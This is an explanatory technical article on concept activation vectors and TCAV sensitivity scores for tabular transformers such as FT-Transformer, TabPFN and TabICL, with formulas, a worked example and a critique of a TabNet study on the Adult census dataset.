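# Concept-based sensitivity scores for transformer predictions on tabular data

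## What is a concept score, and how does a transformer read a table?

A concept-based sensitivity score measures how a trained model's output responds to a concept, which is a property that a person can name, such as "is under 25" or "has a doctorate". To compute a score, an analyst finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that represents the concept, shifts them slightly in that direction and measures the change in the output. Researchers first built such scores for image classifiers. Tables pose a somewhat different problem, partly because their columns already have names that people understand, and partly because the transformers that predict from tables arrange their internal numbers in several ways.

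Adult is a public dataset of 48,842 census records and 14 columns, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) includes it among eleven test sets. Suppose a model for this task gives people with doctorates a high chance of a high income. It may be using the doctorate itself, or only columns that go with it, such as occupation, age and weekly hours. Accuracy cannot show which, because two models could make nearly the same predictions while only one of them uses the doctorate. If the column in question were sex or national origin, a lender using the model could face a legal question.

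### Scoring columns and scoring concepts

Feature attribution, the usual way to explain a tabular prediction, gives each input column a number for its part in the output. Older examples include the coefficients of a logistic regression, and newer ones include Shapley values, which divide one prediction among the columns by a rule from game theory. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, remark that work on explaining TabPFN, a transformer for tables, had been largely limited to such methods.

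For one row of the Adult dataset, an attribution method returns 14 numbers, one per column. One of these columns is education, which has "doctorate" among its values, so its number bears on whether a doctorate affects the prediction. But if the model infers the doctorate partly from occupation and hours, the credit is spread over three columns, and the numbers don't show that those columns are related. If the data's owner deletes the education column, attribution has no number for education, even though the remaining columns may still indicate a doctorate.

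A concept score starts from examples of a concept, such as holding a doctorate. The analyst collects rows of people with doctorates and rows of people without, and the difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups defines the concept. The analyst needs to know who holds a doctorate only for these example rows, and that information can come from outside the table. A concept can therefore correspond to one column, several or none.

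The best-known score of this kind, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), came from research on image classifiers, whose input features are pixels that mean nothing to a person individually. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to measure, for example, how much "striped" matters to the prediction "zebra". They tested it on two widely used image networks and on a model that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

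That motivation only partly applies to tables. A column called "education" is already a human concept, and if a concept is recorded in a single cell, the analyst can edit the cell and run the model again. A concept score is easier to justify for a property like "financially stretched", which no column records but which shows up across income, debts and late payments together. It is also easier to justify for a property that the owner has removed from the table but fears still affects the predictions.

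### Activations, gradients and probes

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces for a given model input is called its activation. The last layers, which turn an activation into an output, form the prediction head. In classification, the head typically produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities.

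The gradient gives, for each number in the activation, the rate at which the logit would change if that number rose slightly. A concept direction is a list of the same length that points from the examples without the concept towards the examples with it. Combining the two gives the sensitivity, which is the rate at which the logit changes, for one input, as the activation moves along the concept direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs whose sensitivity is positive.

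Concept scores require a model with gradients. Ensembles of decision trees, long the default choice for tables, don't have them, because a tree splits its input at thresholds and, as Gorishniy and colleagues note, is not differentiable. So concept scores on tables are relevant mainly when someone uses a neural network instead of trees.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on activations to test whether they carry particular information. A probe could show that the income model's activations separate people with doctorates from people without. Unlike sensitivity, a probe doesn't take into account what the later layers do with the activation, so it can succeed on information that has no effect on the prediction.

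### FT-Transformer: attention across the columns of one row

A transformer works on a set of vectors called tokens. Its central operation, attention, updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, using weights computed from the tokens. In a language model, each token represents a piece of text. For tables, the designer has to choose what a token represents, and tabular transformers differ mostly in that choice.

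FT-Transformer (Feature Tokenizer plus Transformer), which Gorishniy and colleagues proposed, makes one token per column. For a numerical column $j$ with value $x_j$, the token is $b_j + x_j W_j$, where $b_j$ and $W_j$ are vectors that the model learns for that column. For a categorical column, the model looks up a learned vector for the category and adds $b_j$. It then appends one further token, called CLS (for "classification"), which starts out the same for every row. A row of Adult, with six numerical and eight categorical columns, becomes 15 tokens. Attention layers let these tokens exchange information, and the prediction comes from the final state of the CLS token alone:

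$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{Linear}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(T_L^{\mathrm{CLS}})))$$

Here $T_L^{\mathrm{CLS}}$ is the CLS token after the last of $L$ layers. The head rescales it, sets negative entries to zero and takes a weighted sum. CLS works as a summary token because the columns can affect the output only through it.

The analyst trains an FT-Transformer from scratch on one table. After training, a row's activations depend only on that row and the fixed weights. The paper that introduced FT-Transformer found that it did best among deep models on most tasks, but found no overall winner between deep models and boosted trees.

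This design has several consequences for concept scores. The token for a category such as "clerk" is a vector, so it can be moved slightly in any direction even though the category itself is not a quantity. Before the first attention layer, each column token depends only on its own column, so no single token can fully represent a concept that spans several columns. Later tokens mix information across columns, and the token that began as "weekly hours" may also carry a lot of information about occupation. After the last layer, the head does not use the column tokens, so sensitivity there is exactly zero for every concept, however well a probe can read the concept from them. This zero therefore gives no information about the concept.

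### Tabular foundation models: labelled rows as context

A tabular foundation model predicts on a new table without training on it. The user gives the model the labelled rows together with the new rows, and it returns predictions for the new rows in a single pass. In this process, called in-context learning, the labelled rows act as context and the model's weights do not change. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), this shifts computation from training to prediction, where the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of context rows.

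The ability comes from pre-training on many other tables, most of them artificial. A program generates a table and hides some of the labels, and the model learns to give the hidden labels a high probability given the rest of the table. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of generated datasets at about 35 million for its own model and about 130 million for TabPFN v2.

An FT-Transformer stores the link between education and income in its weights. A pre-trained model like TabPFN may never have processed an income record, and has to work out the link from the context rows each time. Whether it relies on the doctorate therefore depends on both the model and the particular labelled rows it is given, and another sample from the same census could in principle give a different answer.

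TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, has used three arrangements of tokens. The original version used one token per row. TabPFN v2 uses one per cell, and Gupta and colleagues describe how it makes a prediction. A labelled row with $d$ columns becomes $d+1$ tokens, including one for its label, and a new row gets a dummy label in the same position. The model then alternates between attention over rows, where a cell exchanges information with cells of the same column in other rows, and attention over columns, where it exchanges information with the rest of its own row. After the last layer, the model maps the new row's dummy-label token to the class logits. With 1,000 labelled rows of Adult and one new row, there would be 1,001 × 15 = 15,015 tokens. In practice there are fewer, because v2 puts pairs of columns into a shared token, according to the overview in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit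 Risk Prediction* (2026).

Cell tokens are expensive. For $n$ rows and $m$ columns, Qu and colleagues give the cost of v2 as growing with $n^2m + nm^2$. Their own line of models, TabICL, brings this down to $n^2 + nm^2$ by compressing each row before the rows interact. For 10,000 rows and 100 columns the second figure is about fifty times smaller, if one ignores constant factors. TabICLv2 works in three stages:

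1. It processes each column down the rows, so that a value's vector reflects how the whole column is distributed.
2. Within each row, CLS tokens gather the column information into one vector, the row embedding.
3. The row embeddings go through a further transformer, in which new rows attend to labelled rows and the model predicts their labels.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) adopted this layout in place of alternating attention. It also replaced the earlier classification head with one that compares a new row's vector with those of the labelled rows and averages those rows' labels, giving closer matches more weight.

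The newest TabPFN in late 2026 is TabPFN-3.5, dated 14 September. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes TabPFN-3's layout at twice the width, with eight CLS tokens per row instead of four, for tables of up to a million rows and 6,000 columns. Prior Labs has made it the default in its software package, which can still load the v2 weights. TabICLv2 appears to be the current TabICL, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) still built on it at the end of October. Google entered the field in June with TabFM, announced in *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026). According to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), TabFM also uses one token per row at the in-context stage.

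The leading designs have moved away from cell tokens, but Gupta and colleagues studied the internals of TabPFN v2. Their findings are evidence about a model that people can still download and use. They need to be tested separately on TabPFN-3.5 because its vectors represent different things.

### Where to read an activation

A concept score always belongs to one place in one model. The table below lists the candidates.

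| Model | Column token | Summary token or row embedding | Input to the prediction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | One per column, at every layer | The CLS token, at every layer | The CLS token after the last layer |
| TabPFN v2 | One per cell or pair of cells, for context rows and new rows | No separate summary; the row's label token comes closest | The new row's label token after the last layer |
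| TabICLv2 | Each token mixes three columns, and exists only before compression | CLS tokens, compressed into one vector per row | The new row's vector after the last in-context layer |
| TabPFN-3 and 3.5 | As in TabICLv2 | Four (3) or eight (3.5) CLS tokens, joined into one vector per row | The new row's vector after the last in-context layer, which a classifier compares with the labelled rows' vectors |

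TabICLv2 groups each column with two others because columns with similar distributions could otherwise end up with nearly the same representation. When the table has at least seven columns, no two columns share more than one group. Because of this mixing, TabICLv2 has no token that represents a single column, such as education, on its own.

Context rows need more care than new rows because TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 add the label to every token of a labelled row at the start. Suppose an analyst subtracts the average activation of context rows for people without doctorates from the average for people with them. People with doctorates are more likely to have the label "high income", so the resulting direction will contain some of the label as well as the concept, and moving along it could raise the logit for that reason alone. Feeding the example rows in as new rows, without labels, keeps their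 own labels from entering the activations directly, but it does not remove the problem completely, because new rows attend to labelled rows and their vectors come to carry the predicted label.

By default, TabPFN-3.5 runs eight passes over differently permuted copies of the dataset and combines the results into its final prediction. One person therefore has eight activations at each layer, and a concept direction computed from one pass may not fit another. An analyst can compute a direction and a score for each pass, or use a single pass, which gives a cleaner measurement but of something slightly different from the prediction users receive.

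## How is a concept score computed?

To compute a TCAV score, an analyst needs a trained model, one of its layers, one output class and two sets of examples. The model's weights stay fixed. Suppose the model is an FT-Transformer trained on Adult, the concept is "holds a doctorate", the class is "high income", and the analyst reads the CLS token after the last attention layer.

The chosen layer $l$ divides the model into two parts. The first part, $f_l$, turns an input $x$ into its activation $f_l(x)$, a list of $m$ numbers. The second part, $h_{l,k}$, turns an activation into the logit of class $k$. In this example, the second part is the prediction head.

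### From examples to a score

The analyst begins with a set $P$ of inputs that have the concept and a comparison set $N$, usually a random sample. Kim and colleagues managed with 30 pictures for some concepts. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60, based on how accurately its directions separated concept images from random ones in three image networks. Neither figure comes from work on tabular data.

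A random sample will contain some inputs that have the concept. If a third of the people in a table are women, about a third of the people in a random $N$ for the concept "female" will be women too. With $P$ and $N$ of equal size, even a classifier that recognises every woman gets only about 83% of the examples right. When the table records the concept, the analyst can avoid this by leaving rows that have the concept out of $N$.

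The analyst runs both sets through $f_l$, records the activations and fits a concept direction $v$, a vector of $m$ numbers that points from $N$ towards $P$. Several formulas for $v$ appear below. Kim and colleagues scale $v$ to length 1.

The next step uses different rows: the set $X_k$ of all inputs labelled as class $k$, here the high earners. For each of them the analyst computes the gradient of the class-$k$ logit at that person's activation, written $\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$, and takes its dot product with $v$. The result is the sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ for input $x$:

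$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The middle expression is the rate of change itself, for a step of size $\epsilon$ along $v$. The right-hand side is how software computes it, and the two agree wherever $h_{l,k}$ is smooth. If $X_k^{+}$ denotes the members of $X_k$ whose sensitivity is above zero, and vertical bars give the size of a set, the TCAV score is

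$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{|X_k^{+}|}{|X_k|}$$

A score of 0.9 would mean that a small step in the doctorate direction raises the high-income logit for 90% of high earners. The score does not depend on how many of those people have a doctorate, and most do not. In the usual interpretation, given in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), a concept pushes towards the class if its score is near 1, pushes away from it if the score is near 0, and has no consistent effect if the score is near 0.5. Even a meaningless set of examples yields some direction, so Kim and colleagues refit $v$ against many random sets, typically 500, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

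Researchers differ in which rows they count. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compute the fraction over inputs that contain the concept. For the income model, these would be doctorate holders at every income, whereas the original definition uses high earners at every level of education. The gradient generally varies from row to row, so the two fractions can differ, and a published score is hard to interpret unless its author states which rows were used.

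The sensitivity of a single logit can be positive even when the predicted probability doesn't change. If a model has one logit for "high income" and one for "low income", the probability depends only on the difference between them, so a step that raises both equally has no effect on it. Taking the gradient of the difference between the two logits avoids this problem.

### Fitting the direction

The original method gets $v$ from a linear classifier. Let $a_i$ be the activation of example $i$, and let $t_i$ be $+1$ if the example belongs to $P$ and $-1$ if it belongs to $N$. The classifier computes $w \cdot a_i + b$ and predicts "concept" when the result is positive. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two predictions, so $v$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. The number $b$ shifts the boundary without turning it and is not used further.

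According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original code uses a linear support vector machine by default and also offers logistic regression. Pahde and colleagues write the support vector machine's objective as

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\ 1 - t_i(w \cdot a_i + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the fit favours a short $w$. An example adds nothing to the sum once it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Logistic regression replaces each term of the sum with $\log(1 + e^{-t_i(w \cdot a_i + b)})$, which gets small but never reaches zero, so every example keeps some influence on $w$.

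The difference-of-means direction needs no training at all:

$$v \propto \mu_P - \mu_N, \qquad \mu_P = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} f_l(x), \qquad \mu_N = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} f_l(x)$$

Wenkmann and Garreau credit the difference of the two means to 2019 work by Martin. Pahde and colleagues reach it by reversing the classifier's problem, predicting each entry of the activation from the concept label rather than the label from the activation. They call the resulting list of slopes a pattern CAV and prove that, for a yes-or-no concept, it equals the difference of the two means. The slopes describe how the average activation differs when the concept is present. The classifier's weights are instead the combination that best separates the two sets, which may include entries that are unrelated to the concept but help cancel noise.

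Stray concept examples in $N$ do little harm here. If a share $p$ of a random $N$ has the concept, the expected difference is multiplied by $1-p$ and keeps its direction. Scaling the difference to length 1 undoes this shrinkage, though some extra noise remains.

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, subtracts the mean of all the examples instead of the mean of $N$:

$$v \propto \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\big(f_l(x) - \mu_{P \cup N}\big) = \frac{|N|}{|P|+|N|}\,(\mu_P - \mu_N)$$

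The second equality holds because the overall mean lies on the line between the two group means. FastCAV and difference of means are thus the same direction after scaling, so evidence about one applies to the other. Across seven image networks, Schmalwasser and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.81 to 0.90 between FastCAV and support vector machine directions. They call this high, though it corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. FastCAV was also 46 times faster on average. Those networks had activations with hundreds of thousands of numbers, far more than one token of a tabular transformer, so speed is a weaker reason to prefer FastCAV for tables.

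Schmalwasser and colleagues also work out when the two approaches should agree. Fisher's discriminant, a classical linear classifier, uses the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_P - \mu_N)$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the activation's entries vary together within each group. If the entries vary equally and independently, $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales the difference of means without changing its direction. If the entries are correlated, the two directions differ, sometimes enough to change the conclusion someone would draw from a score.

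### Four activations worked by hand

Take a layer with just two numbers, $a = (a_1, a_2)$, followed by the head

$$h(a) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}(a_1) - \mathrm{relu}(a_2)$$

where relu replaces a negative number with zero. The first entry of the gradient is 2 when $a_1$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The second entry is −1 when $a_2$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. Let the concept direction be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and let the class have four inputs.

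| Activation | Output $h(a)$ | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | Yes |
| (1, −1) | 2 | (2, 0) | 1.2 | Yes |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | (0, −1) | −0.8 | No |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which by the usual reading means no consistent effect. The mean sensitivity keeps the sizes:

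$$\bar{S}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} S_{C,k,l}(x) = \frac{0.4 + 1.2 - 0.8 + 0}{4} = 0.2$$

So a small step along $v$ does raise the output on average, by about a fifth of the step's length. Kim and colleagues noted that an analyst could use the magnitudes, but they chose the count because it is easy to interpret across a whole class.

The count does not reflect the size of the sensitivities. If the 2 in the head were 20, the first two sensitivities would be 11.2 and 12, and the mean would be 5.6. If it were 1.4, they would be 0.04 and 0.84, and the mean would be 0.02. The TCAV score would be 0.5 in both cases, the same as with the original head.

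The count also treats zero sensitivity the same as negative sensitivity, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV*. Reversing the direction, so that it points away from the concept, changes the four sensitivities to −0.4, −1.2, 0.8 and 0, and the score drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If none of the sensitivities were zero, a score of 0.5 would stay the same after reversal. So 0.5 is not the natural midpoint in a model where many inputs have exactly zero sensitivity. *α-TCAV* proposes a smooth version of the count in which a zero contributes one half.

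A zero also holds only for very small steps. From (−1, −1), a step of length 1 along $v$ leaves the output at 0, a step of length 2 takes it to −0.2, and a step of length 5 takes it to 1.

Positive and negative values cancel in the mean sensitivity, so a concept that strongly raises the logit for half the class and strongly lowers it for the other half can average zero. The mean also doubles if $v$ or the logits double, whereas the TCAV score doesn't change. The length of $v$ therefore has to be fixed before comparing two concepts. Even then, comparing means across models is risky because their logits may be on different scales.

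Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, reports a magnitude score. According to Captum's *Concept-based Interpretability*, this score is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. For the four activations, that gives 1.6 / 2.4, or about 0.67. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the score, and neither do inputs with zero sensitivity.

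The library also lets the user replace the gradient with other attribution methods, which can change the sign of the sensitivity. One such method multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the activation. At the activation (1, 3), the ordinary sensitivity is 0.4, but after this multiplication the dot product with $v$ is 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2. The input now counts against the concept instead of in favour of it, so scores computed this way are not comparable with the score defined above.

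### Relative concepts

A direction from random people towards people with doctorates will include much that people with any higher degree share. To isolate the doctorate, the analyst can replace the random set with examples of a second concept, such as "holds a master's degree". Kim and colleagues introduced this "relative CAV" because the directions for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often overlap a good deal.

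For a direction $v$ found with a classifier, *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) gives the condition, slightly simplified here, as $v \cdot a \geq 0$ for activations $a$ of the first concept and $v \cdot a < 0$ for activations of the second. With means, the direction is the difference between the mean activations of concepts $C$ and $D$, $\mu_C - \mu_D$. A positive sensitivity means that a small step from the master's side towards the doctorate side raises the logit. Kim and colleagues also pooled several alternatives, comparing striped textures with a combined set of dotted and meshed ones.

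Mean sensitivities behave simply under this change. If the analyst measures both concepts against the same $N$ and leaves the directions unscaled, then

$$(\mu_C - \mu_N) - (\mu_D - \mu_N) = \mu_C - \mu_D$$

and the relative sensitivity of each input is just the difference between its two ordinary sensitivities. TCAV scores do not subtract in this way. Suppose every high earner has a sensitivity of 0.3 to the doctorate direction and 0.5 to the master's direction. Both concepts score 1, yet the relative score for doctorate against master's is 0. Someone who saw only that 0 might conclude that a doctorate lowers the income prediction, when it merely raises it less than a master's degree does.

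### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues ran all their tests on images. In GoogleNet and Inception V3, which sort photographs into object classes, the scores mostly matched common sense. For example, red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. More uncomfortably, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a concept for one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the networks on either concept.

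Agreement with common sense is weak evidence that the method works, because a reader who expects stripes to matter will accept a high score either way. The paper therefore includes a controlled test, in which the researchers wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on datasets with different amounts of caption noise. At a noise level of 0.3, a random word replaced the correct caption in 30% of the pictures. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If a network's accuracy collapsed, it must have been using the captions; otherwise, it must have been using the images.

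For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the image at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high. For cucumbers, how much they relied on the image changed with the noise level, and the TCAV scores changed accordingly. In a separate study, 50 people used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, to judge which concept was more important. They identified it correctly only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

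The caption test is the paper's best evidence, though it is a fairly easy case. It compared only two concepts, and the researchers could randomize the link between them at will. In a census table, education, occupation and hours worked are already correlated.

The medical case concerned diabetic retinopathy, which doctors grade from 0 to 4 using signs visible in a photograph of the retina. For level 4, the most severe, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for one that they don't. For level 1, aneurysms scored fairly high, although doctors associate them with a more severe grade. The model also often mistook level 1 for level 2, which is consistent with that score. A doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at level 1. Too much weight on aneurysms is a plausible explanation for the error, but the researchers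 did not edit the aneurysms out of the photographs to see whether the predictions changed.

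## How are concepts defined for table rows, and what have the scores found?

Many tabular concepts are easy to define because an analyst can filter the rows, for example by age to test "under 25", whereas testing an image concept such as "striped" requires collecting pictures of striped things. But the two groups of rows will usually differ in much more than age, and the concept direction will also reflect those other differences.

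### Conditions, expert labels and learned concepts

The simplest tabular concept is a true-or-false condition on one or more columns. *Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) uses conditions such as "education is doctorate" and "the first column is positive and the second is negative". Rows that meet the condition are the examples, and the remaining rows are the comparison set. The rows need no hand labeling, though editing the cell is often an alternative to this approach.

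A concept can also be a label from an expert. Sometimes a rule computes the label from several columns. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) uses prostate cancer grades, which follow from two scores that a pathologist gives the tumour. In other cases the label comes from outside the model's inputs. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) uses complications of a heart attack as concepts for a model that receives only the patient's history and admission measurements. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) defines concepts with rules over events in hospital records, such as "received an anti-inflammatory drug and later developed kidney injury".

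Finally, a network can learn its concepts from the data. In *TabCBM*, Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues (2023) say they give the first definition of a high-level concept for tabular data. They use it to build concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts as part of making their final prediction. These models can learn with labels for some or none of the concepts, and an expert can correct a wrongly predicted concept to get a new prediction. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* describes XNNTab, which learns a dictionary of features inside a tabular network and automatically assigns each one a meaning. Both methods build concepts into a new model, whereas TCAV examines an existing one.

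Four studies have computed concept scores on tables or health records:

| Study | Model | Data | Concepts | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mincu and colleagues | Recurrent network | Hospital records of 47,296 patients | Four, defined by rules over events or by sex | Change in the predicted probability along a concept direction |
| Pendyala and Choi | TabNet | An artificial table and Adult | Six and five column conditions | Mean sensitivity |
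| Crabbé and van der Schaar | Multilayer perceptron | 171,942 men with prostate cancer | Five cancer grades | Share of a class that lies in the concept's region |
| Bai and colleagues | Differentiable model of unstated type | 1,700 heart-attack patients | Eleven complications | Change in the output per unit of predicted concept |

None of these models is a transformer. No published study appears to have computed a concept score on FT-Transformer, TabPFN, TabICL or a similar model. The closest work, by Gupta and colleagues, probes TabPFN v2 but doesn't measure sensitivity. The popularity of decision trees may be part of the reason. *ConceptDistil* (2022) argues that, because gradient boosting is still common on tables, the field needs a concept method that works for any type of model.

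The four studies also use four different scores, and none relies on the original TCAV fraction for its tabular results. Their numbers therefore can't be compared with each other or with the image scores for zebras and fire engines.

### TabNet on a table with a known answer

Pendyala and Choi's study is the most direct attempt to apply TCAV to tabular data. It began as a university course project in 2020 and appeared as a preprint in 2022. Their model, TabNet, processes a row in several decision steps. At each step, an attention mechanism selects some of the columns, and the model adds the step's output to a running total that it uses to make its prediction. Unlike FT-Transformer, TabNet has no column tokens that exchange information, so the fact that both models use attention is not a good reason to expect them to behave alike. Pendyala and Choi read the running total after each step and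 fit one classifier direction to it for each concept.

The paper calls its result a TCAV score, but its formula is the mean sensitivity. This mean can be negative, and a few rows with very large gradients can dominate it.

Their first test uses an artificial table with a million training rows and 100,000 test rows. The class depends only on the signs of the first two columns, $X_1$ and $X_2$. If the signs differ, the class is 1, and if they agree, it is 0. This rule is known as XOR, or "exclusive or". Neither column gives any information about the class on its own. Pendyala and Choi defined six concepts:

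| Concept | Expected effect on class 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 > 0$ and $X_2 < 0$ | Raises it | Positive score |
| $X_1 < 0$ and $X_2 > 0$ | Raises it | Positive score |
| $X_1 > 0$ and $X_2 > 0$ | Lowers it | Negative score |
| $X_1 < 0$ and $X_2 < 0$ | Lowers it | Negative score |
| $X_5 > 0$ | None | Dropped after a significance test |
| $X_{10} < 0$ | None | Dropped after a significance test |

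For class 0, the four signs were reversed, as they should be. This is a reasonable sanity check but an easy one to pass, because every row that meets the first condition belongs to class 1. If TabNet's activations had merged the four combinations of signs of $X_1$ and $X_2$ into two clusters, one per class, the classifier for the first concept would still find a direction pointing roughly towards class 1, and the score would still be positive. So the result doesn't show that TabNet represents the four combinations separately. The six concepts also leave out the harder case of a condition on a single column, such as $X_1 > 0$, whose effect on the class reverses with the sign of $X_2$.

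The two irrelevant concepts dropped out because their classifiers did no better than guessing. TabNet had apparently discarded those columns, so the classifiers had no information about them. That is the correct outcome for this table, where the columns are independent. In a census table, a concept that the model doesn't use will often correlate with columns that it does use, so a classifier could easily find a direction for it. The XOR test doesn't show whether the score would be near zero in that case, which is a more important question.

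### Real, generated and uniformly sampled rows

For the Adult dataset, Pendyala and Choi chose five concepts: age under 25, native country Mexico, female, native country India, and doctorate. They also compared four sources of example rows: TabNet's training data, the test data, rows from a generator called CTGAN, and uniformly sampled rows. They always computed the scores on test data.

CTGAN is a neural network that learns to produce artificial rows resembling those of a real table. One option is to train two generators per concept, for instance one on people under 25 and one on everyone else. Pendyala and Choi point out that a single generator for the whole table is enough. If it reproduces the table's distribution, then keeping only its rows with age under 25 gives the same distribution as a generator trained on people under 25:

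$$\Pr\nolimits_{A}(r) = \Pr\nolimits_{D}(r \mid \text{age} < 25)$$

Here $r$ is a row, $D$ is the distribution of the whole table, and $A$ is the distribution of the concept's examples. One trained generator can therefore work for any number of concepts.

The scores from generated rows ranked the five concepts in the same order as the scores from real rows. Pendyala and Choi conclude that CTGAN can help when there are too few real rows. That may be true when an analyst can't use the original data, for example for privacy reasons, but it is less convincing for rare concepts. If a table has only a few dozen people from one country, the generator learned about that group from those same people, so sampling 1,000 artificial ones adds no new information about the group.

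For uniform sampling, Pendyala and Choi drew each column independently, taking numbers evenly between the column's minimum and maximum and categories evenly from the possible values. This worked much worse on Adult, where the accuracy of the resulting classifiers varied so much that the directions were unreliable. On the XOR table, sampling the relevant columns uniformly gave almost the same scores as before. These results support their explanation that independent sampling does little harm when the columns are independent but produces unrealistic rows when they are not. For instance, Adult records education both as a category and as a number, so uniform sampling can combine a doctorate with the number for primary school.

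People with doctorates also tend to be older and to work in different occupations, so the direction from real rows partly reflects age and occupation. Uniform sampling removes those links, which helps isolate the doctorate, but it produces rows unlike anything in the model's training data, and activations for such rows may be a poor guide to how the model treats real people.

### Why the income scores could follow base rates

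In the Adult training data, the share of people with low incomes is highest among people under 25, followed by people from Mexico, women, people from India and people with doctorates. The concept scores had the same order, though the paper shows them only in charts. Pendyala and Choi take this match as evidence that TCAV reveals the biases in the training data.

Five concepts can be ordered in 120 ways, so the match is probably not a coincidence. However, correlation between the concepts and income could produce it even if the model used none of them. A short calculation, not from the paper, shows how.

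Let $m_1$ be the average activation of high earners and $m_0$ that of low earners. Let $p_C$ be the share of high earners among people with concept $C$, and $p_{\neg C}$ the share among people without it. Suppose that, within each income group, people with and without the concept have the same average activation. The concept then makes no difference to the average activation once income is known. Each group's average is a mixture of $m_1$ and $m_0$, so the difference of means is

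$$\mu_P - \mu_N = (p_C - p_{\neg C})(m_1 - m_0)$$

The concept direction is just the income direction multiplied by the gap in income rates. In any model that predicts income well, a step from $m_0$ towards $m_1$ should normally raise the high-income logit. "Doctorate" therefore gets a positive sensitivity and "under 25" a negative one, whether or not the model uses either concept.

If the analyst scales each direction to length 1, this simple version leaves only the signs. Real concept directions also contain something specific to the concept, which brings the order back. Write $\delta$ for the gap $p_C - p_{\neg C}$, $D$ for the distance between $m_0$ and $m_1$, and $r$ for the length of the specific part, which is perpendicular to the income direction. If the head ignores that part completely, the sensitivity is

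$$S = s\,\frac{\delta D}{\sqrt{\delta^2 D^2 + r^2}}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity to a step of length 1 in the income direction. With $s = D = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, gaps of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.2 give sensitivities of about 0.86, −0.32 and −0.55. The scores follow the gaps even though the output doesn't respond to the specific part of any concept. For rare concepts, ranking by gap is nearly the same as ranking by base rate, because almost everyone belongs to the comparison group.

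Pendyala and Choi used classifier directions, for which these equations hold only approximately. The problem still remains, because a classifier that separates people with doctorates from everyone else can also use the income-related part of the activation. Comparing the concept scores with the average predicted probability of a high income for each of the five groups would help to judge their result. If both put the groups in the same order, the concept scores have added little to the predictions.

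### Concept scores as a measure of fairness

Pendyala and Choi also use the scores to test fairness. They fit one direction for "female" and another for "male", and call a model fair at a layer if the two scores are equal for every class. A second version of the test requires the gradient to be, on average, at 90 degrees to each concept direction, so that a small step towards "female" or "male" leaves the output unchanged.

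Under the first definition, when there are only two groups, the examples for one concept are the comparison set for the other. A classifier that treats both sides alike therefore gives the two concepts directions that differ only in sign. The mean sensitivities are then $\bar S$ and $-\bar S$, which are equal only if both are zero. This can happen because sex has no effect or because positive and negative sensitivities cancel.

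To test the measure, Pendyala and Choi trained several TabNets on differently balanced versions of the Adult training data, so that the models had different gaps between the rates at which they predicted a high income for women and for men. Demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires this gap to be zero. The larger the gap in favour of men, the further the "female" score fell below zero and the "male" score rose above it.

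We would expect this agreement from the calculation above, because a model that predicts high incomes more often for men will usually place men's activations further along the income direction. The parity gap can be computed from the predictions alone, but Pendyala and Choi say the concept measure has the advantage that it can identify the layers that contribute to biased predictions. Their experiment doesn't test that claim because it compares whole models. A test would require a model with a known bias at a known layer.

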